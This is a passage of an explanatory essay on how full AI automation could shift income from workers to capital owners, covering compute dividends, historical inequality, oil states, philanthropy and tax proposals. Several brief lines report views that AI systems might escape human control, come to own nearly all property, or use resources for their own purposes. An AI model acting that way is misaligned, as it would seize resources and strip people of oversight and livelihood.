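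These results assume that all work can be done with a finite amount of compute, that the supply of compute grows without limit, that markets are competitive, and that doubling all inputs doubles output. Restrepo notes that the wage guarantee can fail if AI uses up a finite resource that workers also need. This case matters most for non-owners. Workers in the zone without AI could not produce as much as before if data centres had taken their land and energy.

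Restrepo does not consider owners who buy compute for pleasure, but the wage formula suggests how their demand would affect wages. Suppose owners want so many simulated worlds that the price of compute doubles. Replacing the worker in the example would then cost $60 an hour, so the wage could rise to $60. If goods that make up 30% of the worker's spending also doubled in price and other prices stayed the same, the cost of living would rise by 30%. The worker could still buy about 54% more than before, but someone on a fixed transfer could buy 23% less.

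The worker's gain depends on how much compute goes into everything else. If machines made all goods, the price of those goods would double along with the price of compute, and the higher wage would buy no more than before. The same happens in the long run in Restrepo's model, where a unit of compute always produces the same amount of goods. While compute is still scarce, heavy personal use could help workers whom machines can already replace. But it would take compute away from production, and in the model total wages tend to rise as production gets more compute. So personal demand could raise some wages, but it would be a poor substitute for transfers, especially for people without jobs.

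### Giving everyone a share of compute

Altman suggested in a 2024 interview that people might one day receive a "universal basic compute" instead of a basic income. Everyone would get a share of a future AI system's capacity, which they could use, sell or donate to research. Restrepo proposes distributing the income from compute through universal dividends, or treating compute as a public or semi-public resource, like land.

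If 10% of the electricity that data centres are expected to use in 2030 went to a common pool, each of 8 billion people would get about 12.5 kilowatt-hours a year, enough to run a 1-kilowatt agent for half a day. The number of data centres would have to grow several hundredfold before the same 10% could run one such agent for each person all year, although more efficient agents would make this possible much sooner.

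If each person received a fixed number of computations, their share would be worth little once compute became cheap. A fixed percentage of all compute would grow with the total, though in Song's model even chip owners can lose their income if technology makes the existing stock more than sufficient. People would also need to be able to sell their share to pay for housing, since compute can't replace land. The right to sell makes the proposal similar to a cash dividend. Its main advantage over cash may be that recipients would still have their own AI if the companies that control compute refused to sell to them or charged too much.

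### Minds that could benefit more than people

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom consider who should receive resources if software can have wellbeing. They argue that some digital minds, which they call "super-beneficiaries", could gain far more from the same resources than people can. A digital mind might need less energy to live, and it might experience many years of life in one calendar year. Its designers might also give it stronger pleasures than any human can feel.

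Satiation would then limit consumption much less, because resources that would add little to one person's life could support many new digital minds with good lives. An owner who cared about total wellbeing might then regard every transfer to a human as a waste. This argument depends on digital minds being conscious and on a way of adding up wellbeing across individuals. Many philosophers reject that method because it could justify neglecting everyone who gains less wellbeing from the same resources.

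Shulman and Bostrom suggest a compromise. If digital minds received 99.99% of resources and humans 0.01%, someone who cared only about total wellbeing would get about 99.99% of what they wanted. Humans could also do extremely well if output had grown enough. But output would have to grow 10,000-fold for 0.01% of it to equal all of today's output. People would also do badly under the compromise if the price of land or energy rose in step with output.

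A government that guaranteed compute to every mind would also have to limit copying, or make those who create new minds pay for them. If a digital person and all their copies each made one new copy a day, there would be about a billion of them after 30 days. At 1 kilowatt each, they would need a third of the electricity the world now uses. Children raise a similar problem under a basic income.

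## How earlier growth was shared and what automation could change

So far, the people who owned land and machines have needed other people to work them. That need gave workers a claim on growth even under rulers who did not want to share it, and full automation would end that need.

### What past elites left for everyone else

No elite can take everything for long, because people who can't eat stop producing. A very poor society therefore can't be very unequal. Suppose 100 people, including a ruler, need 10 units of income each to survive and produce 1,050 between them. After feeding the other 99, the ruler can keep at most 60. If they produce 2,000, the ruler can keep up to 1,010.

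Milanovic, Lindert and Williamson (2011), in *Pre-Industrial Inequality*, used this idea to estimate how much of the possible inequality past elites actually imposed. Their measure is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same income and 100 when one person has all of it. If the elite is tiny and everyone else only just survives:

maximum Gini = 100 × (1 − 1/*a*)

Here *a* is average income as a multiple of what a person needs to survive. The maximum Gini is 50 when *a* is 2, and 80 when *a* is 5. Milanovic and his co-authors call the curve of these maximums the inequality possibility frontier. A society's extraction ratio is its actual Gini divided by its maximum.

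The figures for England and Wales in 1688 come from a table by Gregory King, who estimated the size and average income of 31 classes, from lords to vagrants. Average income was 4.7 times subsistence, so the Gini could have been as high as 79. The actual Gini was about 45, or 57% of that maximum, a share called the extraction ratio.

That was low for the time. The average ratio in 28 pre-industrial societies was 77%, against just under 40% in a typical country in 2000. The estimated ratio for Mughal India in 1750 was 113%, which should be impossible. Either the estimates are wrong, or some Indians had too little to live on and were dying. All these figures depend on rough guesses about incomes, often by a single observer.

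The ratio has fallen mostly because countries have become richer. The average Gini was 46 in the pre-industrial societies and 41 in the countries that now cover the same territory, so the rich still receive a fairly similar share of a much larger total. The incomes of the poor have therefore grown roughly as fast as the total, which supports the argument that a small share is enough.

A high extraction ratio also need not mean poverty in a very rich economy. Suppose average income is 10,000 times subsistence and 99% of people share 1% of total income equally. The Gini and the extraction ratio are then both about 98, higher than the extraction ratio in all but four of the 28 societies, yet each of those people has about 100 times what they need to survive. However, there is no historical example of an elite that took 99% of income and left everyone else comfortable.

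### Britain's long wait

In England and Wales, the extraction ratio fell to 55% in 1759, then rose to about 61% by 1801 as industry began to grow. In *Engels' pause*, Allen (2009) found that output per British worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, but real wages by only 12%. Over the next 60 years, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%. Most people who started work in 1780 died before these larger wage gains.

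Allen's explanation is that the new technology needed far more capital than Britain had. The return on capital rose from about 10% a year in the late eighteenth century to over 20% by the middle of the nineteenth, and capital's share of income doubled from 20% to over 40%. Owners saved much of their profit and used it to build mills and railways. In his account, this investment eventually provided enough capital to use the new technology fully, and wages then began to rise with output.

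Crafts (2020) disputes part of this in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*. He puts the growth in output per worker from 1780 to 1840 at 38 or 39%, while other historians' estimates of wage growth over the same years go as high as 46%. He estimates that labour's share of income was 56% in 1800 and 60% in 1860. Profits did take a growing share, but at the expense of landlords.

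The two accounts differ partly because Crafts compares wages with the prices of what Britain produced as well as what workers bought. Cotton cloth and other exported manufactures were getting much cheaper, but workers spent most of their money on other things, such as food. Workers could therefore keep their share of the value of output even though their living standards grew more slowly than output. Non-owners in an automated economy would face the same problem if machine-made goods became cheap and housing did not.

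Crafts also points to rapid population growth, which he estimates would have cut wages by about a quarter between 1770 and 1820 in an earlier economy. He writes that economists who want an example of labour-saving technology badly reducing labour's share "must look elsewhere". His data are newer than Allen's, so the case for a large fall in labour's share looks weak. The slow growth in living standards is harder to dispute, at least up to the 1820s.

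### Growth, war and plague

The broadest modern evidence comes from David Dollar and Aart Kraay's *Growth Is Good for the Poor* (2002), which compared 92 countries over four decades and found that the average income of the poorest fifth rose in proportion to the overall average. If the poorest fifth averaged 30 when the overall average was 100, they could expect about 60 when it reached 200. Dollar and Kraay later worked with Tatjana Kleineberg and found much the same for the poorest two-fifths in 118 countries.

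This is an average, and some countries are far from it. Thomas Piketty, Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman estimated in 2018 that American income per adult had grown by about 60% since 1980, while the poorer half had gained almost nothing before taxes and transfers and about 20% after them. Gerald Auten and David Splinter made different assumptions about income missing from tax records and found larger gains for the poorer half. Even so, many people in a rich democracy can evidently gain little from a generation of growth.

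Growth that raises all incomes in proportion leaves inequality unchanged. Scheidel argues in *The Great Leveler* that only four kinds of disaster have greatly reduced it: wars that mobilize whole populations, revolutions, the collapse of states, and plagues. In Japan, the share of income going to the richest 1% fell from about a fifth before the Second World War to about 6% by its end. Scheidel told Stanford FSI, in *Stanford historian uncovers a grim correlation between violence and inequality*, that reversing the present rise in inequality might be "nearly impossible".

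His claim is probably too strong. Inequality fell across most of Latin America in the 2000s without a war or revolution, as wages rose for less educated workers and governments paid cash benefits to poor families. But the fall was modest compared with Japan's. A levelling that destroys the fortunes of the rich is also worth much less than growth to someone who wants a decent life, and the poor usually suffer too when a state collapses.

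Most of Scheidel's levellers also worked because rulers and owners needed people. Survivors of the Black Death earned more because lords had fewer workers to farm their fields. Governments that conscripted millions of men in the world wars taxed the rich heavily and promised soldiers a better life afterwards. If machines did the farming and the fighting, a plague would not raise wages and a war would give ordinary people little to bargain with. Revolutions might fail too. Trammell and Patel note that a ruling elite with a robotic army could suppress one without any popular support.

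### Why machines used to raise wages

Workers shared in growth largely because people had to operate the machines. As owners bought more hammers, each hammer brought in less and each worker became more valuable. Economists call two inputs complements when each makes the other more useful, as hammers and workers do, and substitutes when one can replace the other.

The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, measured earlier how easily machines could replace land. It can also measure how easily they replace workers. Suppose capital starts with a third of all income and owners then build *m* times as much capital per worker, with no other change in technology:

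capital share / labour share = 0.5 × *m*^((*σ* − 1)/*σ*)

The table shows what happens when *m* is 100.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output | Capital share | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 times as high | 0.5% | 2.2 times as high |
| 1 | 4.6 times as high | 33% | 4.6 times as high |
| 2 | 16 times as high | 83% | 4 times as high |
| Perfect substitutes | 34 times as high | 98% | unchanged |

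When *σ* is below 1, owners who build more machines receive a smaller share of income. Most evidence suggests that *σ* has been below 1 in the past. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour in the American economy. They also note that inventors mostly try to save labour, which would make little sense if machines were the scarcer input. Capital's share still stayed between 20 and 40% in rich countries because technology made workers more productive as capital accumulated, so capital never grew far ahead of labour.

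In the third row, workers lose most of their share but still earn four times as much as before. They would be better off if prices stayed the same. But if land made up 30% of their spending and its price rose 16-fold with output, they would need 5.5 times their old wage to live as before, so they would be worse off.

Automation may favour owners long before it is complete. Moll, Rachel and Restrepo argue in *Uneven Growth* that it raises the return on wealth, which goes to people who already have some, and that wages at the bottom are then more likely to stagnate. Allen found both rising returns and stagnant wages in early industrial Britain.

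### Who would own the machines

The economist Thomas Piketty argued in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) that wealth tends to concentrate unless wars or taxes intervene, because the rich save more than others and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, when machines needed workers, but expect full automation to make his theory true.

Nearly all incomes would then depend on what people own, and ownership is very unequal. According to Trammell and Patel, the Gini coefficient in the United States is 42 for income before redistribution, 75 for wealth, and well over 90 for publicly traded shares. About 42% of Americans own no shares at all. Among the poorer half, houses make up about half of all wealth, and ordinary houses would not help run an automated economy. Even fewer people own young AI companies, which might gain the most.

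If everyone saved the same fraction of income and earned the same return, inequality would stop rising at some high level. Trammell and Patel suggest an income Gini of 95 as an example. The highest on record for any country is 63, in South Africa in 2014. However, they do not expect inequality to level off, because small differences in saving rates and returns compound.

Suppose two people have equal fortunes and both earn 10% a year. One reinvests nine-tenths of the income and the other reinvests half, so their fortunes grow by 9% and 5% a year. After a century, the first fortune is about 5,500 times its original size and the second about 130 times, so the first is 42 times as large as the second. The person who saved less is still very rich, but someone who had nothing to invest still has nothing.

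Returns also differ, because large investors can afford better advice and can buy into private companies that ordinary savers can't. Private firms held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% today. Trammell and Patel attribute the increase mainly to the growing value of ideas and software, which outsiders find hard to assess. AI might reverse the trend by making such firms easier to value, but they don't know which effect would be stronger.

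In the past, new entrepreneurs often became richer than old wealthy families, and heirs often wasted their inheritances. If machines did the inventing, the fastest-growing companies would have no human founders to enrich. Heirs could still waste a fortune, but their family could never earn another by working.

The effect on poor countries could be more serious. For about 75 years, the world's poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest. They had many workers with low productivity, which imported machines and methods quickly raised. The World Bank credits China's growth since about 1980 with lifting nearly 800 million people out of extreme poverty. Under full automation, a factory owner would have no reason to go where workers are plentiful and cheap. Countries' incomes would then stay roughly in proportion to the capital they started with, and a poor country would have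 no obvious way to catch up unless it had valuable energy or minerals. Even then, the income might go abroad. Foreigners own about half of South Africa's natural resources, for example.

### Would labour's share really vanish?

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that capital's share may rise but doubts that it would reach 100%. He argues that this would require either machines that replace people perfectly in every task or capital that grows without limit relative to labour. Capital keeps growing only while the next machine earns enough to cover its loss of value and reward the owner for waiting. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value each year because better models appear, and savers want 3%, the next machine must earn 33% a year, however many machines there already are. If returns fall below that level, capital stops growing, perhaps with its share at 70 or 80%.

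Workers could be far worse off if the share approaches 100% than if it stops at 80%. In the earlier example, output rose from 100 to 10,000, and non-owners needed 1,842 to live as before if land prices kept pace with output. A labour share of 20% would give them 2,000, just enough, while a labour share of 1% would give them 100.

Albrecht's point about depreciation is weaker than it looks. Hardware loses value quickly because the same money will soon buy much better hardware, which also lets owners replace an old machine with several equivalents. Falling machine prices can therefore speed up the growth of machine labour even as they make each machine a worse investment. His other reason, that owners might run short of land or energy, seems stronger. But such a shortage would not help non-owners much, since land and energy would be expensive for them too.

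*Growth, Automation and the Long-Run Share of Labor* (Ray and Mookherjee, 2021) argues that labour's share of income could vanish even if people always had work that machines had not yet taken over. The crucial step is the automation of robot production itself. Robots then become ever cheaper relative to human workers, and one occupation after another is automated. Workers keep moving to jobs that people still do better. But unless people spend a growing part of their income on the products of those jobs as they get richer, demand for those products can't keep up with the accumulation of capital, and labour's share tends to zero. Imas's relational sector could prevent this only if people spent a growing part of their income on it.

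Further automation also has to be funded from savings. In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, Edhan and Hellman (2026) point out that workers contribute savings as well as work. Suppose further automation costs 22 a year. Workers earn 60 and save 5% of it, or 3, while owners of machines and AI earn 40 and save half, or 20. The owners' savings fall short by 2, so automation still depends on workers' savings. If more automation then shifts 15 of income from workers to owners, owners save 27.5 and can fund further automation alone. Edhan and Hellman call this point breakaway.

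In the model, automation can bring breakaway closer even if it slightly reduces total output, because it moves income to the people whose saving pays for more automation. Automation can also stall if workers lose income before owners have enough to keep funding it alone. Average pay in the remaining jobs can rise while the number of jobs shrinks, so those who still work are not necessarily badly paid. But after breakaway, owners no longer depend on workers' savings, and under full automation they would not depend on workers' labor either.

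Philip Bond and Lukas Kremens (2023) model the distribution of income as automation approaches completion. Edhan and Hellman describe the model as being about financial frictions, the obstacles that keep some people from investing on the same terms as others. These obstacles matter more as wages shrink, because a salary can partly make up for poor returns. After a century, someone who reinvests everything at 8% a year has less than a sixth as much as someone who started with the same sum and reinvested everything at 10%.

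Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, agrees that extreme inequality follows from Trammell and Patel's assumptions but finds them hard to believe. Those assumptions require humans to stay in control of far more capable AI systems, keep owning most of the capital, and keep respecting one another's property on the scale of galaxies. He argues that if AI systems could own property, they would soon own nearly all of it. If they could not, the people in power might still see no reason to respect old property claims.

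Mowshowitz also denies that inequality alone would be a problem. He thinks someone with a thousand times today's wealth and no fear of ageing could be happy while other people owned galaxies. A very small tax would pay for such a life, provided that somebody could enforce it. He differs most from Trammell and Patel on enforcement. They think ordinary people might keep some power because many of them could still do great damage, for instance with engineered viruses. Mowshowitz sides with critics who expect people's share of the capacity for violence to fall towards zero along with their share of income. Help for people without capital would then be charity, even if it had another name in law.

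### Saving as a use of output

Machines that build other machines produce nothing people can consume now, so owners who reinvest in them can keep output from non-owners, just as they can by building palaces. Unlike palaces, these machines also increase later output.

In *The Economic Consequences of the Peace* (1919), Keynes described the nineteenth century as a bargain between the rich and the rest of society. The rich received most of the income on the understanding that they would invest it, and everyone else accepted this because the investment made everyone richer over time. Workers eventually benefited because employers needed them to operate the new capital.

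Karen Dynan, Jonathan Skinner and Stephen Zeldes found in *Do the Rich Save More?* (2004) that saving rates in the United States rose with income, from less than 5% of income in the poorest fifth of households to more than 40% in the richest twentieth. They compared households by long-run income, so the pattern does not simply reflect people saving more in an unusually good year.

Christopher Carroll argues in *Why Do the Rich Save So Much?* that future spending by the rich or their heirs can't explain how much the richest households keep. He concludes that the simplest explanation is that they value wealth for its own sake, or for the power and status it brings. As an illustration, suppose a person values another dollar of spending at 1/*c*², where *c* is what they spend, and another dollar of wealth at 1/*k*, where *k* is what they keep. They do best when *k* equals *c*². Someone with 110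 then spends 10 and keeps 100, and someone with 10,100 spends 100 and keeps 10,000. The share they keep rises from 91% to 99%, and would continue to rise with more money.

Owners of this kind might compete with non-owners for land and energy, which their machines would need, but they would not compete for beaches or nurses. As with owners who always want another space settlement, every dollar they gave away would leave them less to spend on things they wanted.

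How much the rich help other people by saving depends on what those people are entitled to. Suppose annual output is 100, each unit of annual output requires 2 units of capital, and owners hold all the machines but must give non-owners 10% of output. If owners reinvest a fifth of their income, output grows by 9% a year, and non-owners' annual income rises from 10 to 24 after ten years. If owners reinvest four-fifths, output grows by 36% a year and non-owners' income reaches 216. Non-owners with a fixed share of output therefore gain far more when the rich save heavily, as long as they can get by for the first few years.

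Now suppose non-owners have no claim on total output and instead own a tenth of the machines. They need the income to live on, so they spend all 10 each year, while owners again reinvest four-fifths of what they earn. After ten years, owners receive about 2,600 a year and non-owners still receive 10, now 0.4% of the total. Non-owners are no worse off than before if they buy only machine-made goods, but if they rent land, the owners' growing wealth may price them out of it.

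In both cases, owners who save heavily now have a much larger economy to draw on later, so a long delay is less harmful than it sounds, provided that the owners or their heirs eventually share. But a larger gift later doesn't help someone who needs medicine this year. Owners can also use reinvestment as an excuse never to share, because as long as machines multiply quickly, they could always give more by waiting another year.

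### Countries that already live on something other than work

Oil states are the closest precedent for an economy that does not need most of its people's labour. In these states, a few thousand engineers can produce most of the country's income, and whoever runs the government controls that income.

Norway taxes oil profits at 78% and invests its oil revenue in a public fund. By late 2025 the fund was worth about $2 trillion, more than $350,000 for each Norwegian, and it pays for part of the government's spending on schools, hospitals and pensions every year. Equatorial Guinea found large amounts of oil in the 1990s and soon had one of the highest outputs per person in Africa, but a 2006 survey found about three-quarters of its people in poverty. A French court later convicted the president's son, who was also vice-president, of embezzling public money that paid for a mansion in Paris and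 a collection of sports cars.

Other cases fall in between. Botswana, one of the world's poorest countries in 1966, spent much of its diamond income on roads, schools and clinics, but remains one of the most unequal. Qatar and Kuwait give citizens subsidized housing, free health care and well-paid government jobs, but in Qatar nearly nine in ten residents are foreigners who receive few of these benefits. So a government can share generously with citizens whose work it does not need and still leave out most of its residents.

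Rulers' fear of revolt explains some of this generosity, and robot guards could remove that fear. When uprisings spread through Arab countries in 2011, the Saudi king announced about $130 billion of extra spending on housing, jobs and benefits.

Halvor Mehlum, Karl Moene and Ragnar Torvik (2006) compared resource-rich countries and found that natural wealth tended to slow growth only where institutions were weak, for example where courts did not stop officials from taking what they liked. The comparison can't establish cause, since corrupt rulers also weaken courts. But it is evidence against the idea that unearned income must end up with a few people.

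These states are imperfect models of full automation. They still need people, many of them from abroad, to build their cities and clean their houses, and they sell their oil to economies that run on human labor. Their rulers also depend on foreign banks, allies and courts, as the case in Paris illustrates. A fully automated economy that covered the whole world would have no outside economy to depend on, and no such economy has existed.

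The order of events may matter as much as the source of the money. When an oil company made Norway's first large find in 1969, parliament had controlled the country's governments since 1884 and nearly all adults had been able to vote since 1913. Voters could decide how to share the oil money before anyone had grown powerful from it. In Equatorial Guinea, a family that had seized power in 1979 was already in charge when the oil arrived.

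## Giving, taxes and guaranteed shares of output

Owners who no longer needed workers could still choose to support them. Whether their gifts would keep up with a growing economy depends on how fast they tire of their own consumption and of giving.

Suppose an owner divides an income *y* between consumption *c* and gifts *d*, and has wellbeing of:

ln(*c*) + *a* × ln(*d*)

An extra dollar is worth 1/*c* to the owner if spent and *a*/*d* if given away. The owner does best when these values are equal, which means giving away *a*/(1 + *a*) of any income, or 4.8% if *a* is 0.05.

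Now suppose an extra dollar of consumption is always worth the same to the owner, so wellbeing is *c* + *a* × ln(*d*). An extra dollar of consumption adds 1 to wellbeing and an extra dollar of gifts adds *a*/*d*, so the owner gives *a* and no more, however rich the owner becomes. Trammell's argument about new products makes this case more plausible, since new things to buy could keep extra consumption valuable at any income.

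An owner whose wants are satisfied can give far more. Someone who wants nothing beyond what *n* dollars a year can buy loses nothing by giving away the remaining *y* − *n*, so even slight goodwill would be enough to motivate the gift.

| Owner's yearly income | Gifts if both wishes weaken (*a* = 0.05) | Gifts if only the wish to give weakens (*a* = $5 million) | Possible gifts if wants stop at $50 million |
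|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $4.8 million | $5 million | $50 million |
| $10 billion | $476 million | $5 million | $9.95 billion |
| $1 trillion | $47.6 billion | $5 million | $999.95 billion |

After hundredfold growth, gifts of 4.8% would easily cover the 0.6% that non-owners would need to break even if prices stayed the same, but would fall far short of the 18.4% they would need if land prices rose in step with output.

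### What rich people give now

Americans have given about 2% of national output to charity each year since the 1970s, while output per person has more than doubled. This fits the first case, in which gifts are a constant share of income.

The very rich give a larger share of their income but only a small share of their wealth. The consultancy Bridgespan estimated that American families with at least $500 million gave away 1.2% of their assets in 2017. If their investments earned 9% a year, roughly the stock market's long-run average, they gave about 13% of that income and their fortunes kept growing. In 2010 Bill Gates and Warren Buffett launched the Giving Pledge, in which very rich people promise to give away at least half their wealth. In 2025 the Institute for Policy Studies found that 32 of the first 57 American signatories were still billionaires, and that their combined wealth had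 more than doubled after inflation.

Most of this money goes to institutions such as universities, hospitals and churches. Only about 6% of American giving goes to international causes. If owners gave 13% of their income and 6% of that reached poor people abroad, those people would receive about 0.8% of the owners' income.

Ending extreme poverty (living on less than roughly $2 to $3 a day) would already cost less than that. If officials knew how far each household was below the poverty line, they could close the gap for 0.08% of world output a year. *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (2026) accounts for the much cruder information that real programmes have, using household surveys from 34 countries where 76% of the world's poor live. It estimates that cutting the poverty rate there from 13% to 1% would cost $211 billion a year, and that doing the same worldwide would take about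 0.28% of world output. An earlier version by Sahoo, Blumenstock and colleagues (2025) found that such a programme would cost 5.5 times as much as perfectly targeted payments, but 19% as much as a basic income for everyone.

Cost has not been the main obstacle to ending absolute poverty for a long time. An article carried by the American radio station KUNC (2011) argued that even an inefficient cash programme could end it for less than $100 billion a year, or 0.25% of rich countries' output. The article attributed governments' reluctance to tight budgets and doubts about whether aid works. In 2024 rich countries gave 0.33% of their national income in official aid, less than half of the 0.7% target that the United Nations set in 1970, and several large donors have since cut their aid.

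Unpaid bills like this are strong evidence that a small enough necessary share doesn't guarantee somebody will pay it. But the same countries spend about a fifth of their output on pensions, health care and benefits for their own people. Voters evidently share much more with fellow citizens than with foreigners, so non-owners in countries with little AI wealth would be in the weakest position.

### Why owners might prefer to pay together

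An owner can lose rank by giving alone, just as he can by building a shorter yacht alone. Suppose three owners have 120, 110 and 100 to spend on yachts. If the richest gives away 15%, he has 102 left and drops to second place. If all three give 15%, they have 102, 93.5 and 85 left, so the ranking stays the same and other people receive 49.5. The owners also lose little by giving jointly when they compete for something that already exists, such as a famous villa, because the same owner still makes the highest bid and pays less.

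Generous owners have another reason to want a tax. Suppose each of 1,000 owners values a dollar given to the poor as much as one cent of their own. None would give a dollar alone. But if a tax takes $1 from each of them, the poor receive $1,000, which is worth $10 to every owner. In 1962, the economist Milton Friedman, who usually opposed government programmes, made a similar argument for public help to the poor.

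Both arguments require the tax to reach all the rivals, because an owner who moved to a country without it would overtake those who stayed. Neither argument applies to an owner who values each new space settlement as much as the last, because that owner loses the same number of settlements whether or not others pay.

In 2008 Frank proposed a progressive consumption tax that relies on the status argument. Each family would report its income and how much it had saved. The government would treat the difference as spending and tax the amount above a basic allowance, at rates that rose with total spending. At a top rate of 100%, a $10 million extension to a mansion would cost the owner $20 million, including tax. If everyone who had planned such an extension built a $5 million one instead, each would still pay $10 million, half of it in tax, and the mansions would keep their ranking.

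Ordinary sales taxes take a larger share of income from the poor, who spend most of what they earn. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) suggest making consumption taxes progressive, citing Frank's proposal. The main weakness of a progressive consumption tax is that owners who reinvest nearly all their income would pay almost no tax. Tax officials would also have to decide whether projects such as a private city on Mars were consumption or investment.

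### How much redistribution it might take

In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (2026), Korinek, Jones and colleagues model three scenarios for the American economy up to 2030. They wrote the paper for the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, and stress that the scenarios are not predictions. The table compares each scenario with an economy without AI.

| Outcome in 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
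|---|---|---|---|
| Total output | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Labour share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Total labour income | +0.6% | +1.4% | +0.5% |
| Total pay in office, sales, professional and management jobs | −0.3% | −4.6% | −31.0% |
| Total capital income | +3.1% | +18.9% | +81.4% |
| Unemployment (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the extreme scenario, output is 1.324 times what it would have been without AI, and workers get 45.2% of it. That equals 59.8% of output without AI, which is almost exactly what workers as a group would have earned anyway, so nearly all the gains go to owners of capital. But office workers and professionals lose nearly a third of their pay. Restoring it would take about 9% of output a year, roughly what the United States spends on Social Security and Medicare together, and the rest of the economy would still be more than 20% better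 off. Korinek and colleagues know of no precedent for transfers of that size in response to new technology.

Compensation can also use up most of the gains. In one variation, AI automates a lot of work but makes it only moderately more productive, and investors are slow to build new machines. Protecting the same workers would then take 84% of the added output.

The economist Alex Tabarrok is more optimistic in Marginal Revolution's *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?* (2026). He asks what transfer would give workers as much as they would have had without AI, assuming that the economy would then have grown by 2% a year and labour would have kept 60% of output. If AI raises growth to *g* and labour's share falls to *L*, after *t* years the answer is:

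transfer as a share of output = 0.6 × (1.02/(1 + *g*))^*t* − *L*

With 10% growth and a labour share of 22.9%, workers need a transfer of 5.3% of output after ten years. They need none with 4.1% growth and a labour share of 51.4%. But they can need a transfer even when the technology is weak. With 2.1% growth and a labour share of 56.6%, it is 2.7% of output.

Full automation is a harder test. If the labour share were zero, the required share under the formula would fall from 28% of output after ten years of 10% growth to 6% after thirty and 1.4% after fifty. The formula also assumes that workers' living costs rise no faster than other prices, so the share would be larger if land became expensive relative to other goods.

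*AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie* (Tabarrok, 2026) argues that Korinek and colleagues overstate how hard the adjustment would be. Over ten years, many accountants would retire and young people would train as nurses instead. Governments could also move taxes from wages to consumption. With a labour share of 45%, each dollar moved this way saves workers about 55 cents, because owners of capital do more of the spending. The paper adds that governments have raised large sums quickly before. American unemployment benefits reached about 2.5% of output in 2020, and Britain paid its slaveowners one-time compensation of about 5% of output when it abolished slavery.

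These precedents are less reassuring than Tabarrok suggests. The American benefits were temporary, and 9% of output every year is a much larger commitment. Britain compensated slave owners, who had property and political influence, while the people they had enslaved received nothing.

The size of the transfer also depends on the goal. Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, model workers who build AI, whose pay rises, and workers whom AI can replace, whose pay falls. A tax on the first group supports the second. In a simple version with two equally large groups that start on equal pay, the required tax rates are:

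| AI productivity, compared with the start | Tax that keeps the losers' old standard of living | Tax that keeps both groups' incomes equal |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 25% | 37.5% |
| 25 times | 16% | 48% |
| 100 times | 9% | 49.5% |
| 10,000 times | 1% | 50% |

The first tax peaks and then becomes trivial, which fits the argument that a small share is enough, but the second never falls. People who expect a small tax to be enough are usually thinking of the first goal, while people who worry about inequality may be thinking of the second.

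Governments could try to fund a basic income from the profits of AI firms alone. Nayebi calculates in *An AI Capability Threshold for Rent-Funded Universal Basic Income* (2025) that these profits could pay for a basic income of 11% of output, or about $10,000 a year per American, once AI is five to six times as productive as existing automation. That assumes the public receives 15% of the returns. If it received 33%, AI would need to be only three times as productive. Nayebi finds that monopolies make the basic income easier to fund because they earn more profit. But in Jackson and Kanik's model, a monopolist keeps AI scarce, which leaves less output to share, and early profits are too small to compensate the workers who lose out.

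### Taxes for an economy without wages

Most governments depend heavily on taxing work. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, show that as labour's share of income falls towards zero, so does the maximum revenue a labour tax can raise. They recommend relying mainly on consumption taxes while people still consume most of what the economy produces.

Their reason is that taxing the return on savings discourages investment more the longer the money stays invested. If $100 earns 10% a year, it grows to $1,745 in 30 years. A 30% tax on each year's return reduces growth to 7% and leaves the saver with $761, which is 56% less. A tax that takes 30% of whatever people spend takes the same share whether they spend the money now or in 30 years. It also reaches existing fortunes, because their owners pay the tax when they spend the money.

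In a model without labour, a high enough consumption tax with equal payments to everyone could make people's consumption almost equal without reducing investment. Real governments would have to keep the tax much lower, because people would avoid it by hiding purchases or making more at home. Robots could make home production a much bigger problem, since someone whose own machines could quarry stone and build a palace would hardly need to buy anything. Korinek and Lockwood accept that some tax on returns to capital might then be worthwhile. They also favour taxing scarcity rents throughout.

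Consumption taxes fail more seriously if little output is consumed. American tax revenue is currently about 25% of output and consumption is about two-thirds, so raising all of that revenue from consumption would require a tax rate of 37.5%. If owners reinvested so much that consumption fell to 10% of output, the rate would have to be 250%. Korinek and Lockwood worry about an economy in which nearly all output goes into more machines, because a few owners already have all they want or because AI systems use resources for their own purposes.

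They compare taxing such an economy to harvesting a growing tree. In their simplest model, the best yearly tax on the machines equals the rate at which people prefer consumption now to consumption later, often estimated at about 4%. If the stock of machines would grow by 20% a year untaxed, it would grow by about 15% under a 4% tax and about 7% under an 11% tax. The higher tax gives people nearly three times as much at first, but the lower tax gives them more after about 14 years. People who prefer a steadier income would choose the higher rate, and so presumably would anyone without other income.

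Taxing AI's output directly may not work for long. Growiec and colleagues expect software to become so abundant that its share of income falls towards zero, while computers and robots stay scarce and nearly all income goes to their owners. A tax on each piece of text or video that AI produces would then raise very little. A tax on the machines could keep raising money, but owners could move them abroad unless countries cooperated.

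### Cash, services, public funds and shares

Governments can pass on the revenue in several ways. Trammell and Ho (2026) argue in *Controlling the capital after AGI* that these differ mainly in how much control people get over the capital that produces the income.

| Form of support | What people receive | Their control over capital |
|---|---|---|
| Basic income | Regular cash | Only through elections and laws |
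| Basic services | Housing, food or care | Only through elections and laws |
| Public fund | Dividends or services from shares that the state owns | The state votes as a shareholder |
| Capital grant | Shares of their own | Each person votes as a shareholder |

Cash lets people decide what they need, and they could use some of it to buy shares. But where housing is scarce, landlords may take part of it by raising rents, so a government that owned homes could protect tenants better. A share of compute would be another kind of capital grant and would have the limits described earlier.

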